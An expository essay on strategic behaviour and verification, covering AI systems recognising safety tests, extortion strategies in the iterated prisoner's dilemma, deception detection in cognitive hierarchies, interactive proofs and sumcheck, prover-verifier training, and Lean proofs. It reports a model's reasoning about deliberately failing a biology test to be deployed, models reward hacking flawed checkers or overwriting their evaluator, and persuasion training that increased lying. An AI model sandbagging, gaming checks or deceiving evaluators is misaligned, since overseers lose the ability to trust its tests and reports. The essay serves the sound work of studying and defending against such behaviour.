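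Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, show how much the same assumption matters in safety testing. They imagine a company that thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant wants to plant security flaws. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant if it finds none. If a malicious assistant planted a flaw in a random 1% of tasks, it would have less than a 1-in-20,000 chance of passing, so a clean result would be very reassuring. But a malicious assistant that recognised every test and behaved well would always pass, so a clean result would leave the chance of malice at 50%.

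Recognising a test doesn't take much intelligence. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. When researchers tried to weed out fast replicators among evolving digital organisms by measuring replication in test episodes, the organisms evolved to replicate quickly at all other times. More capable systems can also reason about their situation. The written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 at first included a plan to fail part of a biology test, because a high score would have prevented its deployment. The model then wrote that the situation looked like a test of ethical behaviour, and submitted correct answers.

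Alice also has to know that she is simulating the right program. Bobble might give her fake code, change the AI after she has looked at it, or withhold the code to protect trade secrets. A more capable AI doesn't necessarily make these problems worse, but it is probably better at recognizing a sandbox, especially when the real task is too complicated to imitate well.

An AI's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation can support cooperation. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) considered two AI agents that watch a simulation of themselves playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and then play it for real. A single simulation doesn't make them cooperate, because agents that have watched one know they are real and so defect.

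The researchers then let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on down the chain. At each level, the device has a 1% chance of refusing to run another simulation, so the chain eventually stops. However many simulations an agent has seen, its chance of being real is now only 1%. Suppose both agents cooperate until they see a defection and defect from then on. With the payoffs used earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects has a 1% chance of gaining a point and a 99% chance of being in a simulation, where its defection will lead the real agents to defect and it will lose a point. Both agents therefore cooperate.

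The same device can also support unfair bargains, in which one agent threatens to defect unless the other lets itself be exploited every tenth time. Kovařík and colleagues proved that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, with the deepest simulation as the first round.

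## Repeated games in which one player models the other more deeply

When two players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did earlier, so cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be in a player's interest even if neither can read or simulate the other. In *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found a class of simple strategies that can force an unfair share out of such a game. Game theorists had generally assumed that no such strategies existed.

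The repeated game uses the most common prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player's score is its average payoff per round over a very long game.

### Forcing a relation between two scores

Suppose player X remembers only the previous round. X's strategy then consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each way the last round could have gone. Press and Dyson proved that X can choose these so that the two players' scores satisfy

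α s_X + β s_Y + γ = 0

whatever player Y does. X picks the constants α, β and γ, within limits. Press and Dyson called these zero-determinant strategies, because their proof works by making the determinant of a matrix equal zero.

Some of these strategies fix Y's score. For example, X might cooperate with probability 3/4 after mutual cooperation, 1/4 if only X cooperated, 1/2 if only Y cooperated, and 1/4 after mutual defection. Y then averages 2, even if it always cooperates or always defects. X can hold Y to any score from 1 to 3 this way, but can't fix its own.

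An extortionate strategy ties the players' gains over mutual defection together:

s_X − 1 = χ (s_Y − 1)

The number χ is the extortion factor. With a factor of 3, X gains three times as much as Y. One strategy that achieves this is:

| Last round | X's probability of cooperating next | X's payoff minus 1 | Y's payoff minus 1 | X's figure minus 3 times Y's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
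| Only X cooperated | 13/26 | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| Only Y cooperated | 7/26 | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column, divided by 26, is the expected change in X's cooperation from one round to the next. After mutual cooperation, for instance, X goes from having cooperated to cooperating with probability 22/26, a change of −4/26. Over a long game, X switches from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back, so these changes average zero. The last column therefore averages zero, which means X's gain is three times Y's.

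If Y adapts fully, it always cooperates, because that is its best reply. X then stops cooperating with probability 4/26 and starts again with probability 7/26, so it cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. Y gets 3 × 7/11 = 1.91 per round, and X gets 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.73. If Y always defects instead, both get 1, so Y's cooperation helps X three times as much as it helps Y.

With a factor of 5, X scores at most 3.94 and Y at most 1.59. As the factor grows, X's best score approaches 4.33 and Y's approaches 1, which leaves Y almost no reason to cooperate. A factor of 1 is fair, as in tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

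### What a longer memory can't do

Press and Dyson proved that remembering more rounds than X does gives Y no advantage against a fixed strategy like X's. For any strategy that Y bases on a long history, some strategy with one round of memory produces the same scores. Suppose Y consults its last 1,000 rounds and, on average, cooperates 60% of the time after a round of mutual cooperation. Y would do equally well by cooperating with probability 0.6 after every such round. X can't respond to the older rounds, so Y's use of them has the same effect on the scores as choosing at random with the same probabilities.

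However, the equivalent short-memory strategy depends on the opponent, so a player with a long memory can behave like one simple strategy against one opponent and like a different one against another. This may be why memory helps in mixed populations. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, simulated evolution with 164 strategies and found that players with long memories outperformed many strategies that do well in two-player games.

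The theorem also doesn't address opponent modelling. Press and Dyson contrasted two kinds of opponent. An "evolutionary" player adjusts its strategy to raise its own score and ignores what X might be thinking. In their simulations, such a player always ended up giving X the maximum score, though they didn't prove that it must. A player with a theory of mind recognises that X has a strategy and might change it.

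For a player with a theory of mind, the repeated game becomes an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing extra. Y can defect until X offers better terms. Against an extortion factor of 3, complete refusal lowers Y's payoff by 0.91 per round and X's by 2.73. But refusing achieves nothing if X has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, so Y's insight is useful only if X is still paying attention.

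### Making extortion unprofitable

Y can also commit to a strategy. Suppose Y uses a generous zero-determinant strategy, which makes Y's score always fall short of 3 by three times as much as X's does. If X extorts with a factor of 3, the only scores that satisfy both strategies are 2.5 for X and 1.5 for Y. If X lowers its factor to 1, both get 3, so an X that cares about its own score will choose to be fair.

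*Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) calls strategies with this effect "unbending" and identifies several classes of them. An unbending player doesn't need to model its opponent, but it does need the opponent to adapt. If X never changes, the generous Y gets 1.5 per round instead of the 1.91 it could have had. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) instead uses a player that predicts its opponent's moves and then decides whether to go along with them.

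Extortion does badly in evolving populations because extortioners also meet each other. If each insists on gaining three times as much as the other, neither can gain anything, and both get 1. More cooperative strategies can then take over. Extortioners can still help end universal defection, according to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012). They do no worse among defectors than the defectors do, so they can spread by chance. Cooperation then brings higher payoffs against them than against defectors.

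### How people respond to extortion

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students play 60 rounds each against a computer program, without telling them what they were playing against. The program used a strongly or mildly extortionate strategy, or a strongly or mildly generous one. Each point was worth 10 euro cents, according to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*.

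The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents, as the theory requires, but they scored less than the generous programs. Strongly extortionate programs averaged 1.92 points per round, about half of the 3.73 available from a fully cooperative opponent, while strongly generous programs averaged 2.37. People cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortion and 68% against generosity. When a person cooperated 10% less often against strong extortion, their own score fell by about 0.11 points per round and the program's fell by 0.29. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

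Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the experiment with 256 students. They varied the number of rounds (60 or 500) and whether people were told that they were playing a computer. Extortion beat generosity only when people knew their opponent was a computer and played 500 rounds. In that condition, extortion earned 2.94 points per round and generosity earned 2.26, while people cooperated about equally often with both strategies.

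This fits Press and Dyson's analysis, since refusing makes little sense against a machine whose strategy is fixed. But people may also care less about fairness when playing against a machine. Wang and colleagues left open whether a human with a fixed strategy would get the same response.

People also try extortion. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that it succeeds only in games where it is part of a Nash equilibrium, and that cooperation breaks down in other games. Unequal power helps extortioners. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, the more powerful players earned 27.1 cents if they extorted and 22.1 if they didn't, while their partners earned 16.1 and 22.1 cents respectively.

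### Levels of opponent modelling

An evolutionary player has no model of its opponent. Researchers have extended this idea to a series of modeling levels. A level −1 agent only reacts to events. Above that, a level *k* agent models others as level *k* − 1, so a level 0 agent models others as level −1.

A level *k* agent can't represent an opponent at level *k* + 1. Because that opponent models the level *k* agent, the agent's model of the opponent would have to include a complete model of itself, which would again include the opponent, and so on without end. FairBot avoids this regress by searching for a proof of what its opponent does instead of modeling all of the opponent's reasoning. A level *k* agent has no such method, so it mistakes a more sophisticated opponent for one of the simpler types it can represent.

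Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, demonstrated this in an ultimatum game of 12 rounds. In each round, a sender offers part of 1 unit to a receiver, in steps of 0.1. The receiver is at level 0 and knows two kinds of level −1 sender:

- A random sender picks every offer by chance, so the receiver should accept whatever it gets.
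- A threshold sender insists on keeping a minimum of 0.1 or 0.5. It starts with offers near 0 and raises them when the receiver refuses, so the receiver should hold out for more.

A level 1 sender can simulate the receiver, and it uses this to pose as a random sender. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would hardly ever make. Once the receiver concludes that the offers are random, the sender cuts them sharply. The receiver keeps accepting, because a random sender is as likely to produce a run of low offers as any other particular sequence. On average, the sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected if its own minimum was 0.1, and 70% more if it was 0.5.

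### Noticing that something is wrong

The receiver can't work out what the sender is doing, but it can notice that the offers don't look right. Alon and colleagues gave it the following procedure:

1. For each type of sender it knows, the receiver simulates many sequences of offers.
2. It compresses the simulated and actual sequences with gzip, a standard program for shrinking files. Repetitive offers shrink more than random ones, so an unusual result counts against that type.
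3. It also compares its total reward so far with the totals in the simulations.
4. If a type fails either test, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game.
5. If no type is left, the receiver concludes that it faces something it can't model, and rejects every further offer.

Rejecting everything hurts the receiver too, but the threat is meant to prevent the deception from starting. The level 1 sender can simulate the receiver, including its alarm, so it knows that being too greedy will end its income. The receiver doesn't need to persuade the sender that the threat is real, because the sender can predict it using the same ability that made the deception possible.

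With the defence in place, the sender had to vary its offers and keep the receiver's total reward close to what a random sender would give. At one setting, the defence reduced the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's by more than 40%.

A fairer ratio doesn't necessarily mean the receiver earns more. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of strictness for the two tests. Against level 1 senders, the receiver's average ranged from almost nothing to almost 0.5 per round. Against the sender with the 0.1 minimum, some settings left the receiver with less than half of what it would have earned undefended. The sender with the 0.5 minimum took part only when the tests were lenient, because stricter tests would have required offers that weren't worth making.

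The defence gave a clearer result in a zero-sum game. Chance picks one of two payoff tables, and only the row player may learn which one. Neither player sees any payoffs until all 12 rounds are over. The column player pays the row player these amounts:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
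| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the game uses table 1. A level −1 row player chooses the top row, which has the higher average payoff. A level 0 column player infers the table from this choice and picks the middle column, so both players get 0. A level 1 row player starts with the bottom row to suggest that the game uses table 2, and the level 0 column player responds by moving to the left column and loses 4. A level 2 column player recognizes the bluff and picks the right column, which wins it 2 per round.

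The defence lets the level 1 row player notice that no level 0 opponent would choose the right column. The row player then switches to the top row, which has the better worst case, and so plays honestly. The level 2 player's best reply is the middle column, which gives both players 0. The weaker player no longer loses 2 per round, and the stronger player no longer gains anything from its extra level.

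### False alarms and careful deceivers

A truly random sender doesn't respond to threats, so the receiver loses income on a false alarm without deterring anyone. The 40% improvement came at a setting where the receiver's total had to lie between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated totals. With a truly random sender, the total falls outside that range about 60% of the time at any given check. After a single failure, the receiver gives up an average of about 0.5 in every remaining round. Alon and colleagues found that strict settings wiped out nearly all the gains from dealing with random senders.

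The receiver can't calibrate the alarm because it has no model of the deceiver to test the alarm against. It can measure how often the alarm goes off for the types it knows, but not how often the alarm misses a real deception. An honest mistake or an unusually generous sender can also set it off. In an interview with AIhub, Alon described a similar problem in related work, where suspicion protects an agent among deceivers but harms it in a friendlier setting.

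A stronger agent can stay within the expected pattern. Alon and colleagues assumed that the deceiver knows exactly how the alarm works and can predict when it will go off. Their level 1 sender with the 0.1 minimum kept posing as random and adjusted its offers to pass the tests. It set off the alarm only when the offers needed to pass no longer benefited it.

But staying within the pattern limits how much a deceiver can keep. If the receiver accepts everything, a random sender gives away 6 of the 12 units on average, and the 30th percentile is about 5.4. A deceiver that passes the reward test to the end can therefore keep only about 0.6 units more than an average random sender. The threat weakens towards the end of the game, because a sender has nothing to lose by offering 0 in the last round.

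These limits don't depend on how many levels separate the two agents, so a level 5 sender would have to pass the same tests as a level 1 sender. But the protection does depend on the receiver's list of types. The random sender is easy to imitate because almost any offer is plausible from it. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) point out in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, the journal version of the work, that removing it from the list wouldn't be enough, because deception remains possible as long as the receiver treats some other type better than it would treat the deceiver. They suggest using a similar check on language models that might manipulate their users. Such a check would need a description of normal behaviour for a model that can write almost anything, whereas the receiver in the ultimatum game had to consider only a random sender and two threshold senders.

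## A weak verifier questioning one powerful prover

In an interactive proof, a prover, which may have unlimited computing power, claims that a statement is true. A verifier with much less power asks it questions and then accepts or rejects the claim. The proof's guarantee holds against every possible prover, whereas the receiver in the ultimatum game could only test its partner against the types of sender it already knew. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and László Babai introduced a related form the same year.

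MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives two conditions that an interactive proof must meet:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover gets the verifier to accept it with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover, however powerful, can get the verifier to accept it with probability above 1/3.

The soundness error is the greatest probability that the verifier accepts a false claim. The exact fractions don't matter much, because the verifier can repeat the procedure and accept the majority result. If an honest prover always succeeds, the verifier can reject after a single failure, and ten repetitions reduce a soundness error of 1/3 to 1/59,049.

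### Why random questions work

Suppose a colour-blind person has two pens that look the same to them, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person holds the pens behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the friend can always answer correctly. If the pens are identical, the friend can only guess, and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting 20 answers right in a row.

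The verifier never learns to see colours and doesn't need to trust the friend, but it does have to assume that the friend can't see the coin and that the pens don't differ in any way other than colour. A scratch on one pen would let the friend answer every question correctly even if both pens were red. Greater intelligence doesn't help the friend cheat, because reasoning can't reveal how a hidden coin landed.

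Without randomness, a verifier would gain nothing by asking questions, because a strong prover could predict them all and write out the whole conversation in advance for the verifier to read like an ordinary proof. A player in the trust game could use random choices in much the same way, to keep a stronger predictor from learning its move by simulating it.

### The sumcheck protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the sumcheck protocol around 1990. The prover uses it to establish the sum of a polynomial's values over every combination of 0s and 1s. Take this polynomial:

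g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 2x₁³ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃

Its eight values are 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 2 and 4, which add up to 12. A verifier could easily add these itself, but 100 variables would give more than 10^30 values.

The protocol uses a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Here the field is the whole numbers from 0 to 100, and each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 101, so 60 + 50 is 9.

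The verifier fixes one variable at a time:

1. The prover claims that the sum is 12. It leaves x₁ as an unknown X, adds up g over the four combinations of x₂ and x₃, and sends the result, 8X³ + 2X + 1.
2. The verifier checks that the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 12. They are 1 and 11. It then picks a random number from the field, say 2, and sends it to the prover. At 2 the polynomial equals 69, so the prover must now show that g adds up to 69 when x₁ is 2.
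3. The prover leaves x₂ as the unknown and sends X + 34. The verifier checks that 34 + 35 = 69 and picks another random number, say 3, at which the polynomial equals 37.
4. The prover sends 5X + 16. The verifier checks that 16 + 21 = 37 and picks 6, at which the polynomial equals 46.
5. The verifier works out g(2, 3, 6) itself. It gets 16 + 12 + 18 = 46, which matches, so it accepts.

The verifier calculates g only once, at a point that the prover couldn't foresee.

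Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 13. The true first polynomial would fail the check in step 2, so the prover has to send a false one, and each false polynomial leaves it with another false claim to defend:

| Polynomial sent | Values at 0 and 1 | Total needed | Verifier picks | Value there | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8X³ + 3X + 1 | 1 and 12 | 13 | 2 | 71 | 69 |
| 3X + 34 | 34 and 37 | 71 | 3 | 43 | 37 |
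| 11X + 16 | 16 and 27 | 43 | 6 | 82 | 46 |

Each polynomial passes its check, but the verifier then finds that g(2, 3, 6) is 46 and not 82, so it rejects.

The prover would have escaped detection if the verifier had picked 0, where the prover's first polynomial agrees with the true one. The remaining claim would then have been true, and the prover could have answered honestly from then on. A better lie could agree with the true polynomial at three numbers but no more, because two different polynomials of degree 3 or less have the same value at no more than three points, and the verifier rejects any polynomial of higher degree. The prover therefore has at most a 3 in 101 chance of escaping in the first round. The other two variables appear only to the first power, so each later round adds at most 1 in 101. The soundness error is at most 5/101, or about 5%.

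The bound in MIT's notes is the number of variables times the highest degree, divided by the size of the field. Here it is 9/101, because it is calculated as if every variable had degree 3. A larger field reduces the error while adding little work for the verifier. With about 2^128 elements, the error is at most about 1 in 7 × 10^37.

The field also has to be larger than any sum the prover might claim. In the field of 101 elements, 113 is the same number as 12, so the verifier would accept either one.

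### From sums to other questions

Many questions that don't seem to involve polynomials can take this form. In a logical formula, one can replace "y and z" with yz, "y or z" with y + z − yz, and "not y" with 1 − y. For inputs of 0 and 1, the polynomial is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Its sum over all such inputs therefore counts the combinations that make the formula true, and a sum of 0 proves that there are none. For the delivery route that is easy to measure but hard to prove shortest, the formula can describe routes shorter than the proposed one, and the prover can use sumcheck to show that none exist.

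Adi Shamir soon extended the method to prove a famous theorem, IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that have an interactive proof with an efficient verifier, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. The theorem says that the two classes are the same. One question in this class is whether a given player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

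The theorem guarantees that an honest prover exists, but not that anyone could build one. According to MIT's notes, Shamir's protocol can require at least 2^(S log S) steps from the prover for a computation that uses S units of memory. For S = 100, that is about 10^200 steps, even if the computation itself is quick. A failed proof also doesn't show that the claim is false, since the prover may just be too weak. To learn that it is false, the verifier needs a proof of the opposite claim. (For questions in PSPACE, such a proof also exists.)

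### Provers with realistic limits

In a doubly efficient interactive proof, the honest prover does a feasible amount of work, and the verifier does far less work than the original computation would take. Soundness still holds against dishonest provers with unlimited computing power.

Suppose a company reports the number of groups of three people who all know one another in a network of a million people. There are about 1.7 × 10^17 possible groups. Using sumcheck, a verifier can confirm the count in 60 rounds, with work roughly proportional to the size of the table of who knows whom, which has 10^12 entries. The prover does about as much work as examining every group would take.

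Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum found a general method that represents a computation as a circuit, a network of simple operations arranged in layers. Each layer's values can be written as sums over the layer below. The verifier uses sumcheck to turn a claim about the output into a claim about the next layer down, and repeats this until it has a claim about the input, which it can check itself.

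The prover's work grows as a fixed power of the circuit's size. The verifier's work depends mainly on the input's length and the number of layers, so the method saves the verifier the most work when many operations can run at the same time. If each operation depends on the result of the previous one, the verifier saves little or nothing. The circuit must also be regular enough for the verifier to work from a short description of it.

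### Claims that depend on human judgement or the web

These methods require every step of the computation to be written in mathematical form. Someone checking a long AI-written contract can't write the step "a lawyer finds this clause acceptable" as a polynomial. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) treats such a step as a question to an oracle, which gives answers without revealing how it reaches them. The oracle could be a human expert or the web. The aim is to verify a computation that relies on many of the oracle's answers, with the verifier asking the oracle only a few questions.

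Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no interactive proof can do this for every computation. Roughly, if changing any single answer would change the result, a prover can cheat with one false answer, so the verifier has to check all of them. Protocols with two competing provers avoid this problem, but they assume the provers are equally capable and one is truthful.

Chen and colleagues keep a single prover and restrict the problem. They first consider robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The simplest of their protocols for this case works as follows:

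1. The prover runs the computation and lists every question with its answer. It sends the verifier a short code calculated from the list, which commits it to that list.
2. The prover shows that it knows a list that matches the code and leads to the claimed result. (A protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992 does this with very little communication.)
3. The verifier picks 2/ε random places in the list. The prover reveals those entries, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle.

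If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the probability that 2/ε checks all miss them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 14%. If fewer are wrong, the result is still correct because the computation tolerates that many errors. A computation that tolerates 1% of wrong answers needs 200 checks, whether the list has ten thousand entries or a billion. With 1,000 checks, the probability of missing the errors falls to about 1 in 23,000.

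However, a contract may not be robust. One bad clause among 10,000 can ruin it, and 200 random checks have only a 2% chance of finding that clause. Chen and colleagues suggest redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This helps with scattered mistakes, but a dishonest prover can concentrate its lies. To hide one bad clause, it only has to falsify just over half of the answers about that clause, or about one in 20,000 of all the answers. ε would have to be smaller than that, so the verifier would need more than 40,000 checks, whereas asking about every clause once would take only 10,000.

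The code in step 1 also relies on cryptography. A prover that could break it could commit to one list and later reveal entries from another, so this protocol assumes a limit on the prover's abilities. The researchers also give protocols for robust computations that hold against every prover, but these need more rounds and more work from the verifier. Ignoring constant and most logarithmic factors, the costs are:

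| Type of problem | Provers covered | Questions the verifier asks the oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, with questions that don't depend on earlier answers | All | σ/ε | D |
| Robust, with up to *d* levels of dependent questions | All | σ*d*/ε | *d*D |
| Robust, with either kind of question | Those that can't break the cryptography | 1/ε | Fixed number |
| Low-degree oracle | Those that can't break the cryptography | 1 | log *n* |

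*D* is the number of layers in the circuit, *n* is the length of the input, and the soundness error in the first two rows is 2^−σ. Dependent questions require more work because a dishonest prover could otherwise choose between several nearly correct lists. The verifier prevents this by demanding a checksum of each level's questions and answers at the start.

In the last row, the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree, so the computation doesn't have to be robust. The prover commits to two polynomials, G for the questions and F for the answers. The verifier picks a random number *u*, asks the prover for G(*u*) and F(*u*), and then asks the oracle the single question G(*u*). If even one answer in the computation was false, F differs from the true polynomial at almost every number, as in sumcheck, so the oracle's reply will almost certainly not match F(*u*).

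Any database can be extended to such a polynomial. But the random question will usually fall between the database's entries, and answering it generally means processing the whole database, so the verifier needs a source it trusts to do this. A human legal expert can't be that source, because a point between two legal clauses doesn't correspond to any question the expert could answer.

Chen and colleagues have not yet tried the protocols on real tasks. They also leave open what to do when the verifier has no description of the computation, as happens when people train an AI to do something they don't know how to do themselves.

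### When the verifier makes mistakes

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) consider a human verifier who questions a language model and may get some checks wrong. They bound both kinds of error, accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one. The verifier rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it after enough checks have passed, so extra checks make the first error less likely but the second more likely.

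One of their examples is an organiser reviewing a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements and violates one of them. Checking a random requirement has a 1% chance of finding the problem, so the organiser needs about 300 checks to reduce the chance of accepting the schedule to 5%. If the organiser also wrongly sees a problem in 1% of checks, a perfect schedule has only a 5% chance of passing all 300. Checking each requirement once would be much better.

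Random checks work better when each one is likely to expose an error anywhere in the claim. To check the product of two large tables of numbers, one can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of 0s and 1s and compare the results. Rūsiņš Freivalds devised this test in the 1970s, and it exposes a wrong product at least half the time. A wrong product has at most about a 3% chance of passing five tests. A person who errs in 1% of tests still accepts a correct product 95% of the time. Using assumed figures for mental effort, Zhang and colleagues gave an example in which five such tests meet the targets for both accepting wrong products and rejecting correct ones, while multiplying the tables directly with the same total effort does not.

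Another language model can act as the verifier, but then there is no known bound on how often a false claim will pass. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tested off-the-shelf models in both roles on expert-level questions. In simulations that drew on those runs, Zhang and colleagues found that answers the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. When they told the prover to defend a wrong answer, the verifier rejected most of the prover's attempts.

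### Training models to convince a weaker verifier

Nobody has a protocol like sumcheck for most questions that people ask language models, so researchers have tried to train models to give answers that a weaker model can check. Cem Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games for yes-or-no questions in 2021. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues applied them to school mathematics. They trained a prover to argue for correct answers and, in a "sneaky" role, for wrong ones, while a smaller verifier learned to tell the two apart.

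The training made solutions easier to check for people with limited time. But the prover reached 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the loss by splitting the prover's job. They first trained a solver to get correct answers. A second model, the translator, then learned to rewrite each solution in a form that the verifier could check, without changing the answer. The translator also practised the sneaky role. The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was a version of Qwen2 with 1.5 billion. On 1,024 test problems, they got these results:

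| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee point out that the ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. They noticed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but they didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

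The translator doesn't correct the solver's answers, so the verifier has to reject the 43% that were wrong. Kim and Lee proved that the verifier would reject every wrong answer at an equilibrium of their game. Real training only approximates an equilibrium, since the verifier learns from whatever deceptive proofs the sneaky translator happens to find. Still, the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had improved. In a preliminary trial with a verifier a third of the size, the researchers saw little improvement in how easy the solutions were to follow.

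*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes giving weaker models longer and longer portions of a stronger model's reasoning and measuring how their accuracy changes. This test doesn't need human readers.

A verifier can also learn which questions to ask. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained verifiers to question one or more stronger provers, and tested them on a graph problem and on checking computer code.

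### What training does to a flawed verifier

Training can turn a small flaw in a verifier into a large one, because the prover learns to produce whatever passes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects results on models trained with faulty automatic checkers. In one case, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained "python", and training against it cut the model's first-attempt accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the checker instead wrongly accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model didn't learn to exploit a flaw that worked only half the time.

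When a judge gave only yes-or-no verdicts on mathematics problems, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers. In another experiment, where the model could overwrite its own evaluator, it ended up cheating 99.9% of the time and solved 1.2% of problems.

These checkers could have looked reliable on ordinary answers, which would seldom have triggered their flaws. Soundness must hold against every possible prover, so a flaw counts in full even if no prover has found it yet.

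Leaving out the sneaky role also has a drawback. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model playing a prosecutor was rewarded only for moving a juror's opinion towards conviction. Training increased its use of false information and misrepresentation, especially against jurors who were harder to persuade. A sceptical juror who cannot check the facts may therefore get more lies rather than better evidence.

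A safer arrangement is to train only the prover and use a fixed verifier with a proven soundness error. Noga Amit and colleagues call models trained this way self-proving models. In a similar setting, *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) introduces MERLIN-BENCH, a benchmark in which language-model agents must convince a programmed verifier by following a formal protocol. A badly trained prover will fail to convince the verifier of some correct answers, but its chance of getting a wrong one accepted is still no higher than the soundness error. This arrangement works only for questions that already have an interactive proof.

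## Computer-checked proofs written by AI in 2026

The random questions of an interactive proof leave a small chance of error. A proof assistant avoids that chance by checking every step of a written proof, without asking the prover anything. The author writes the statement and the proof in a formal language, and each step must follow by one of a few fixed rules. A simple program can confirm that it does, even if nobody who relies on the result could have found the proof. In 2026, AI companies used two proof assistants, Lean and Rocq, to publish results in physics, cryptography and software security.

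### From a statement to an accepted proof

Lean's kernel checks the proofs. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything else, including automatic proof commands and AI-written code, as "untrusted search". Frequent failures in the search are acceptable because the kernel checks whatever the search produces.

The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* gives a small example, the theorem that "p and q" implies "q and p". Slightly shortened, it looks like this:

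```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  exact And.intro h.right h.left
```

The statement comes before `:=` and covers any two propositions p and q, with ∧ for "and" and → for "implies". The two lines below it are the proof. `intro h` assumes "p and q" and names the assumed proof h. `And.intro` builds a proof of "A and B" from a proof of A followed by a proof of B.

Lean turns these commands into a single expression that converts any proof of "p and q" into a proof of "q and p". The kernel then works out what each part of the expression proves:

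| Part | What it proves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| h | p ∧ q | This is the assumption |
| h.right | q | It is the second half of h |
| h.left | p | It is the first half of h |
| And.intro h.right h.left | q ∧ p | It joins the two proofs in that order |
| The whole expression | p ∧ q → q ∧ p | It turns a proof of the assumption into a proof of the conclusion |

The last row matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If h.left came before h.right, the expression would prove p ∧ q → p ∧ q, and the kernel would reject it.

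Proofs with millions of lines go through the same kind of check. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is an ideal job for language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

### Where a checked proof can mislead

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's guide to such claims, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It fails because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

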